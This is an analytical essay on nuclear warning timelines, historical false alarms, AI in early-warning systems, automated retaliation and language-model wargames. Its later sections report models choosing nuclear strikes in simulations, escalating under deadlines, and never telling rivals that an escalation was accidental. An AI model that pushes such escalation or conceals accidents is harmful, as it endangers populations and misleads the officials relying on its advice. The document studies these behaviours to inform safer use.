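The CSIS games tested whether knowing how capable a rival's AI is changes how players respond in a crisis. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear rival whose moves the organisers had fixed in advance. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, one that knew how capable the rival's AI was and one that knew only that the rival had some AI capability. In the first round, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in strategy or in how much pressure they applied, and players were willing to slow operations to make room for diplomacy. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes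 in the third round, the group that knew the rival's capabilities chose limited strikes and tried to preserve a way out. The other group chose a stronger conventional response, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

That is modest support for openness about military AI. The games had only 29 players, so they could easily have missed real differences in the earlier rounds. CSIS also made about six comparisons and found one significant result. If there were no real effects, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent standard would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. CSIS asks for more observations and more players from outside the United States.

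With that caution, the test gives four cases:

| Who receives the minutes | The opponent knows | The opponent does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The deliberating leader | Both sides can afford to wait | One side can wait, but the other may still act out of fear |
| The next strike | The opponent has a reason to strike first | The opponent overestimates how long it has to respond |

The top left case is the one to aim for, but it is difficult to reach. Horowitz and colleagues observe that the effects of automation are hard to demonstrate before a crisis because they are in software. A government can announce that its ships will wait ten minutes before firing, but its rival cannot inspect the order. The rival can observe how long those ships waited in earlier encounters, so a government that wants its restraint believed has reason to practise it in peacetime, where the other side's sensors can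 detect it.

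## Checking a missile warning within minutes

A navy can order its ships to wait ten minutes before firing, but a government that believes nuclear missiles are on their way has less freedom to wait, because the missiles may destroy its own weapons and its means of ordering their use. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives flight times of 25 to 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and 9 to 12 minutes for a missile launched from a submarine off the coast.

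If a missile warning is false, the irreversible step is retaliation, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Intervening means finding out that the warning is false before leaders act on it. The deadline of minutes applies only to a government that wants to launch before the incoming missiles land, and governments have some choice about whether to do that.

### From the first signal to the order

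American satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor. A first report follows within about 30 seconds, and after two minutes operators should have a probable launch point and direction. The system takes another half-minute to classify the launch as a threat or not. A radar then has to pick up the missile, which takes a further three to seven minutes, depending on the trajectory. Using two kinds of sensor, called *dual phenomenology*, helps catch false alarms because sunlight that may fool an infrared camera should not affect a radar.

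Officers assess the warning in a series of conferences while the sensors continue to collect data. In a *Missile Display Conference*, duty officers at four command posts compare what they see and call the sensor stations to confirm it, which takes about two minutes. The most important post belongs to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning system. A *Threat Assessment Conference* adds senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. A *Missile Attack Conference* brings in the president, and NORAD's commander tells the president whether confidence in the warning is high or low. Marsh allowed roughly a minute for each of these last two conferences.

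If the president orders a launch, officers have to encrypt the order, decrypt and check it at the other end, and unlock the missiles. Marsh estimated that this would take three minutes if everything went as in an exercise, and six allowing for some shock and confusion. The table adds up these estimates, in minutes after the enemy's launch.

| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
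|---|---|---|
| First satellite report complete | 2 | 2 |
| System labels it a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD gives its assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment for a launch order | 24 to 27 | 6 to 9 |
| Left for briefing and decision | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The president has at most three minutes to decide how to respond to a submarine missile, and in the slower cases the radar confirms the attack too late to matter. To get more time, the president would have to act on one kind of sensor. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call this *launch on warning*, and they call waiting until both kinds agree *launch under attack*. Launch on warning gives the president more time to decide but worse evidence. The paper assumes that the United States and Russia would each wait for both kinds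 of sensor in calm times but might act on one in a crisis.

### What the American alarms used the time for

At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the next half-hour from declassified documents. By 2.27, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. Displays at one command post then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while those at another showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called the first conference at 2.39 and raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference at 2.49, although by then every command post reportedly considered the data false. An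 airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

The cause was a cheap computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts, partly to check that the lines worked. Each message had a field for the number of incoming missiles, and the chip inserted the digit 2 there at random. When the fault returned on 6 June, the conference ended after four minutes, but Strategic Air Command kept its own alert going for 17 minutes.

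On 3 June the essential information was available within about three minutes. Officers spent most of the remaining 29 minutes on procedures that gave them no simple way to declare that they distrusted a display. The sensors were correct throughout, so better ones would not have shortened the delay.

According to NORAD figures that Marsh reproduces, conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, with 999 held over the seven years. The often-quoted total of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms from 1977 to 1984 is consistent with these figures if there were another 153 in 1984. Most were far less alarming than that phrase suggests. Only six events, all between 1978 and 1980, led to a higher-level Threat Assessment Conference, about one for every 170 of the lower-level conferences. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests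 and new rules for convening a conference.

Both sensors and computers caused the serious false alarms. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The following month, test data appeared on the live warning display. The National Security Archive also records that ten fighters took off, and that the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs.

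### Two Russian alarms

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, could also look at the satellite's picture, which did not show the launches. He decided after about five minutes that the alarm was probably false, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

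Petrov also had reasons to doubt the warning that did not depend on sensor data. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. The military had accepted it for service only nine months earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, notes that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new.

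Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The computer had already sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. If the General Staff had believed this one, its duty officer would have called the political and military leaders, who could have issued a *preliminary command*. This would have switched on the channels that carry a launch order, without launching anything. Commanders would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union expected that enough of its missiles would survive those explosions for it to retaliate.

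On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere, and a Russian warning radar detected it. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal for issuing the preliminary command, to confer with his military leaders.

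Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that staff demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. In the appendix to their study, Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference that ended with a decision not to retaliate. If Podvig is right, the incident shows little about how leaders use the last minutes they have to decide, but it still shows how much time a working notification system can save.

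A less famous Soviet false alarm came closer to the deadline. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. All the higher command centers received warning of a Chinese missile attack, and the army's command center canceled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

The absence of a nuclear launch in all these cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same incidents may show that the checks work or that luck has held so far, a problem that the political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the Hudson Institute, calls "the catch 22 of close calls". Barrett and colleagues treat 1995 as the only false alarm to reach leaders in calm times. Assuming no prior knowledge, they obtain a range of possible launch probabilities that averages one in three. The average is this high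 because a single case provides little evidence, and even that case would not count if Yeltsin never faced the decision.

Waiting for explosions before responding makes these alarms much less dangerous, because a false alarm produces none. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues for a related policy in which the United States would remove prompt-launch options from its war plans and take its missiles off high alert. It adds that this could discourage China from putting its own weapons on alert. A country that waits would probably lose many land-based missiles in a real attack, so a government will accept the policy only if it trusts the rest of its nuclear forces to survive. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data showing a missile launch. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep adversaries guessing, and that Russia probably still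 follows its older practice of waiting for explosions.

### How often the time runs out

A simple model shows how the time for checking affects the danger. Suppose a false alarm takes *m* minutes to resolve on average, and that people have the same chance of resolving it in each minute that it lasts. The chance that it remains unresolved after *t* minutes is then

exp(−*t*/*m*)

where *t* is the part of *T* left for checking.

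| Time for checking | Unresolved if *m* is 4 minutes | Unresolved if *m* is 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5% | 0.2% |
| 6 minutes | 22% | 5% |
| 3 minutes | 47% | 22% |

The share of alarms left unresolved depends only on the ratio of the time available to the time a check takes. If an adversary moves its missiles closer and cuts the time available from 12 minutes to six, the share rises from 5 to 22 per cent. Checking twice as fast brings it back to 5 per cent.

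Four minutes is a plausible average time for resolving a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues use values from one to six minutes, with 3.5 the most likely. They estimate that a US president who acts on one kind of sensor would have about 20 minutes to decide if the warning is of land-based missiles, and 3.25 minutes if it is of submarine missiles. If *m* is four minutes, fewer than 1 per cent of false alarms would last longer than 20 minutes, but 44 per cent would last longer than 3.25 minutes. For Russia, Barrett and colleagues estimate that the decision time against submarine missiles is practically zero.

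The model assumes that an unresolved alarm has the same chance of being resolved in every minute, which is probably too optimistic for long alarms. Easy cases are resolved early, so an alarm that has lasted ten minutes is likely to be a hard one. Suppose nine in ten alarms take two minutes on average and the rest average 22. The overall average is still four minutes, but 3.4 per cent of alarms remain unresolved after 24 minutes, compared with 0.2 per cent under the simple model. The model also assumes that people always reach the right answer, and it does not predict what leaders will do if they have no answer.

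Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used a mathematical model and NORAD's data to reach a much more alarming conclusion. They found that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. A rough calculation shows how small risks can add up to one this large. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21. If each had a 3 per cent chance of lasting longer than the time available for a decision, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one doing so (1 − 0.97²¹).

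Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every such conference as a false alarm and for assuming that an unresolved one leads automatically to retaliation. Both objections are reasonable. The alert of 3 June 1980 lasted longer than a missile's flight, and nobody launched anything. But it happened in peacetime, and people interpret alarms differently in a crisis. If serious false alarms occur once a year and the chance of a real attack in a quiet year is one in 1,000, almost every alarm is false. If leaders in a crisis think there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack this week, an alarm that week is about as likely to be real as false.

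American procedures strengthened this shift. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. When intelligence reports already pointed to war, a single faulty sensor could therefore raise confidence to that level. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

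### Artificial intelligence in the warning system

The United States is modernising its nuclear command and warning systems, but Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some progress continues, for instance in cybersecurity.

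American officials mostly want to keep AI out of the launch decision but are much more willing to use it in warning. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire said that AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Since 2022, official policy has been to keep people involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" suggests that the policy also covers the assessment the president relies on, although it does not specify how much of that assessment may be prepared by software.

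In the model, AI helps by reducing *m*. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways to do this. Northrop Grumman has worked on software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or find patterns in the data that point to a broken sensor.

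Past false alarms suggest where such tools would help. A program that matched radar tracks with announced launches might have explained the Norwegian rocket in seconds, if somebody had entered the launch notice. Comparing the rocket with earlier launches from the same site could have made matters worse, because it was much bigger. In June 1980, the fault lay in the messages sent out after the sensor readings, so a program that compared those messages with the sensor data would have found it at once, but one that examined only the sensors would have missed it.

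AI will probably speed up the easy cases more than the hard ones, which matter most. In the mixed example above, 12 per cent of alarms remain unresolved after six minutes. If software halves the time needed for the easy nine-tenths of alarms but doesn't speed up the rest, that figure falls only to about 8 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask how a system performs on alarms that puzzled experienced operators, since it may do poorly on these even if its average is good.

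Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Marsh estimated that if false alarms occur once a year in each sensor, independently of the other, two would overlap long enough to permit a mistaken launch against land-based missiles only about once in 19,500 years. But if one false alarm in 100 had a cause that misled both sensors, this would happen about once in 100 years. One AI program that reads both the satellite and the radar data could be such a cause, because a flaw in its training might make it misjudge both. Two separately developed programs would be safer if they were not trained on the same examples.

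An attacker could also create a correlated error on purpose. After the 1980 alarms, Senate investigators worried that an adversary might feed stray data into the network to confuse the command posts. Software that checks for inconsistencies would catch a clumsy attempt, but an intruder who could alter the data before it reached the software might make both sensors appear to agree. The software would then report a false attack with high confidence.

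AI may also remove the clues that make people suspicious. In June 1980 the displays at different posts contradicted each other, and one showed 220 missiles that had already landed. A program that merges all reports into one plausible picture might hide these signs of error. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that calling NORAD may not settle whether the warning is real if the people there do not know how the software produced its assessment. In that case AI would lengthen *m*.

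Knowing that his system was unreliable helped Petrov, and Podvig lists this general distrust among the factors that reduced the danger. Operators would trust better software more, so its remaining errors would be more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better software cuts false alarms from 200 a year to 20, but operators accept one in 500 of them as real instead of one in 10,000. They would then accept a false alarm about once every 25 years instead of once every 50. A lower rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself prove that a warning system has become safer.

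AI in warning is therefore most useful where it gives people reasons they can check for doubting an alarm. Operators also need information that does not pass through the same software, such as the satellite picture Petrov had. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political situation that the software may lack. Someone who knows that no crisis is under way can make that judgment quickly, and the absence of a crisis was one of the things that reassured Petrov.

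### Automated retaliation

Some systems are meant to work without a decision from the leadership. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which could use special command rockets to send launch orders directly to missile silos. According to Podvig, a reserve command post could use it only after the leadership had issued a preliminary command, sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions, and contact with the leaders and the General Staff had been lost.

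Accounts differ on how automatic Dead Hand was. RAND describes the system as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, and lists a false indication from it among the ways a nuclear war could start by mistake. Podvig writes that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have announced to the adversary when they switched it on, but that the idea lacked support and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

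A system of this kind can give leaders more time, because they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they are confident that their forces will retaliate even after the leaders are killed. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attack. The benefit depends on the conditions for firing, since a system that waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership is much harder to set off by mistake than one that reacts to a radar track.

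Automation could also serve an attacker. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a machine could make the threat more believable by taking the decision away from leaders. They ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

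This kind of automation is designed so that nobody in Moscow would have the time or authority to reconsider once NATO had crossed the line. Any intervention would have to come before NATO moved. The threat works only if the other side believes that Moscow could not reconsider, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment. Participants learned from the scenario that the system was automatic, but a real government would have to judge whether it existed, whether it worked and whether Russian leaders had kept a way to switch it off, as they would have every reason to do. Members of parliament might also choose differently in a real crisis, because answering a survey has none of the consequences of abandoning an ally.

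The threatening government would also take a large risk. Its machine would have to detect a NATO intervention and distinguish it from an exercise, a stray aircraft or a faulty report. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call such systems incredibly dangerous. Marsh could object to Sennott and Crissey's model that an unresolved alarm does not automatically lead to a launch, because people still have to decide. That objection does not apply to a machine that fires unless somebody stops it within 12 minutes, so the 5 per cent of false alarms still unresolved at the deadline in the simple model would all lead to a launch.

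## How far to trust AI advice under a deadline

Leaders with little time to decide may turn to an AI adviser because it answers within seconds. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely compressed. But a deadline can change the advice. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three language models in charge of rival nuclear powers. One of them, GPT-5.2, was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply in games with one.

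### How a language-model wargame works

A computer program acts as umpire. It sends each model a text describing the country it leads, its rival, the forces on both sides and what is at stake, then prompts it for a move. Depending on the game, the model picks its move from a menu or describes it in its own words. The program works out the result, adds it to the history and prompts for the next move. Researchers usually score each action by how escalatory it is to compare games.

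Payne's game has two fictional powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its rival's move, announces an intended action and chooses its real one, which may differ. Both sides move at the same time. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender (−95) through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres (1,000). The models receive the descriptions but not the numbers. The side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game outright.

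This rule affects all the results. A losing player can recover by choosing a more violent action than its opponent. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions don't count deaths, and the winner never faces the aftermath.

A game like this can show how a particular model responds to a particular text. If researchers change one feature and rerun the game many times, it can also show what that feature does. It cannot show how likely a human government is to use nuclear weapons. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would run a real nuclear crisis. There has also never been a nuclear war between states to check the results against.

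A model may also repeat history without weighing the current situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. An official who asks about a new crisis could likewise get an answer that fits an old one.

### What the 95 per cent measures

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the menu.

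| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, matches two results in the paper, and news accounts differ on which one they report. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning warnings and shows of force. In 20 of the 21, at least one side reached level 450, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, or went higher. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons. The university's press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling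 in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives it in the headline as the share with nuclear signalling.

The figure of 95 per cent for games with nuclear use is probably a little too high. A player could pass level 450 without firing anything, because levels 850 and 950 are threats against cities but rank above actual strikes on the battlefield. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat without the nuclear use needed to give it full effect under the rules. If these occurred in three separate games without a strike, models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 per cent. The true share therefore lies between 81 and 95 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent, close to the average of the three models' individual rates in the table (76 per cent). The share of games is higher than the share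 of players because a game counts towards the 95 per cent if either player passes 450.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. The other two resulted from a rule that gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a series of tactical strikes in the other. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the rule, which could only make an action more violent, whereas in real crises orders also arrive late or are not carried out.

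The accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The program sent the affected player a private message saying that the escalation was unintended and prompting it to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did. A model drafting a message to calm a crisis after a real accident might likewise fail to say that nobody ordered the attack.

The models also never used any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time. Threats did not make their opponents more accommodating. The other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after any nuclear-level action, including warnings, and 18 per cent of the time after actions at level 450 or above.

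### What the deadline changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and if neither side had won by the deadline, the one holding more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
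|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) in games with a deadline. It reached level 450 in only one open-ended game but in all eight games with a deadline. If the type of game made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

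In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for deposits of rare earth minerals, and whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 would get all of them. On turn 15 GPT-5.2 was behind. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that it would otherwise certainly lose, with no later turn in which to recover. It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude had expected another conventional attack, because for five turns GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced.

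GPT-5.2 played Gemini in a game with a 20-turn deadline, in which each side believed that the other wanted to overthrow its government. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional offensive. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did, and had predicted a conventional attack.

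Claude and Gemini barely changed their behaviour under a deadline, as the averages in the table show. Claude won less often largely because GPT-5.2 had become a more dangerous opponent. GPT-5.2 was unusually restrained without a deadline, and with one it escalated about as much as the other two already did, so these results don't show that language models in general escalate when time is short. They are still a concern for someone choosing an adviser, because GPT-5.2 would have looked the safest of the three in a test without deadlines.

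The deadline was a limit on turns rather than minutes, and the design did not give the models less time to work out a move on the last turn than on the first. The deadline did change the value of waiting, since a player that was behind on the final turn could gain nothing from it. A human team in a real crisis would face the same incentive and would also have less time to think, an effect the experiment does not test.

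It's also uncertain how much of the effect came from the deadline itself. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, and some of their texts were much more alarming. In one, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Another included the instruction that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

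Two observations suggest that the deadline itself mattered. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 or higher in both its games of the contest over minerals, which involved no threat to national survival. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the annihilation scenario in which the program did not enforce the deadline. In those rounds GPT-5.2 chose de-escalation, although it had been told that survival required striking first. Payne gives no figures for them. A proper test would run each scenario many times with and without the deadline and change nothing else.

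Payne's own explanation is that OpenAI trained the model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of what they prefer. He suggests that this gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, so the prospect of certain defeat could still lead it to escalate. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. A simpler explanation is the rules of the game. On the last turn, escalation could win territory and the opponent had no later turn in which to retaliate, so a player that cared only about winning had good reason to escalate.

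### The model or the game

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, came upon the same question by accident. They had expected their AI players to escalate. In their first test, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over an old border dispute, and the players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players had set their own goals in both tests. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

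This suggests that escalation may come from the objective people give a model rather than from a general disposition in the model. League and Dawson stress that they ran each test only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players set their own goals at first and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. They propose varying the goals and the menu separately while keeping the model version and scenario fixed, which would take a few hundred runs.

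Panda and Reddie focus on the training text instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Their private doubts seldom appear in the texts models learn from.

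None of these explanations is enough by itself. In one of Payne's open-ended scenarios, about keeping allies' confidence, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario under the same rules for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, so the model must matter. But the set-up must matter too, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in other scenarios, and League and Dawson's players changed course when Red received an objective.

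Officials who consult a model create part of the set-up themselves. A request such as "How do we settle this dispute on our terms by Friday?" gives the model an objective and a deadline.

### Older experiments and ways to reduce escalation

Two studies from 2024 shaped the expectation that language models escalate conflicts. In one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model play all eight countries in a 14-day simulation. Each country chose from 27 actions, and the simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. All five models escalated at the start of the neutral scenario, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over time in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback,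 escalated most. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate such players. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are several generations old, and Payne points out that the ones in his own study will not stay representative for long either.

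The methods from these studies are still useful for testing remedies. Elbaum and Panter (2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*) took the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues and tried changes that a user without technical training could make. These included lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Actions scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

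| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| First write about balancing goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| First write about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the instruction to write about de-escalation, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten runs to none. Escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with this instruction, compared with 11.1 in the unchanged version.

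The summary of research had a much smaller effect than the instructions to think before acting, and the effect of those instructions depended heavily on what they told the model to think about. This may help explain why Payne's models escalated even though they had to reflect before every move. He asked them to assess their rival, their own abilities and the situation, but not to look for ways to de-escalate.

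Elbaum and Panter tested one small model in one scenario, which is too little to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The scenario also had no deadline that made defeat final. They did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so a country could score well by doing nothing while a rival took advantage. Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is a good one, because it makes the model give that answer more consistently.

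### When caution invites an attack

A low escalation score does not make advice safe, because the opponent also reacts to restraint. One example is the National Security Institute's Taiwan game of December 2023, which began with an American destroyer breaking down near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese vessels surrounded it. Two versions of the committee of deputies that advises the US president, one made up of people and the other played by GPT-4, handled the crisis separately. A team of Americans played China against both.

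The human committee said the navy would escort merchant ships through a Chinese blockade. It imposed massive sanctions and told China that attacking an American satellite was an act of war. It decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups near the Chinese coast. GPT-4 recommended high-level diplomacy, better cyber defences and limited sanctions. It never proposed using the navy to keep the strait open, and its diplomatic messages did not specify the consequences of further escalation. China backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it seized Kinmen and Matsu and kept up the blockade, in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

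The National Security Institute believes that the signals each committee sent shaped China's choice. Payne's open-ended games fit this interpretation. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and their written reasoning described its restraint as an opportunity. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, restraint worked well for 40 turns.

However, the Taiwan game was a single exercise. The China team was not fully separated from the human committee and may have assumed that China's leaders think like Americans. The game also ended after three turns, so it did not show what would have happened if China had called the human committee's bluff. It does not prove that aggression is safer, but it shows that an adviser's caution has to be judged together with the opponent's likely response. It also shows that a model's reputation is a poor guide, since GPT-4 was the cautious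 one here but was among the models that escalated in the study by Rivera and colleagues.

### Checks before acting on the advice

The easiest check is to ask the model again with the date or turn limit deleted and everything else unchanged, then compare the answers. If the model recommends force only when the deadline is included, the case for force depends on the deadline, and officials should find out how firm it is, since their own government may have chosen the date and be able to move it. If the deadline can't be moved, the second answer still shows what they might do if they could gain more time.

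Users should also vary the wording, for example by swapping the names of the countries, describing the crisis from the opponent's side, or asking an open question instead of listing options. Elbaum and Panter cite a study in which seven models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom, so names alone may affect the advice. Varying the objective is particularly important. A user who has asked how to win the dispute should also ask how to keep it from becoming a war, and see which recommendations appear in both answers.

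Asking a model once is not enough, because it may recommend severe actions only rarely. If it recommends an irreversible step in one run out of ten, that recommendation has a 65 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten runs and a 96 per cent chance in 30. But repeating the question cannot reveal a bias that affects every run. To find such a bias, League and Dawson recommend comparing the model with outside references such as other models, historical cases or human players.

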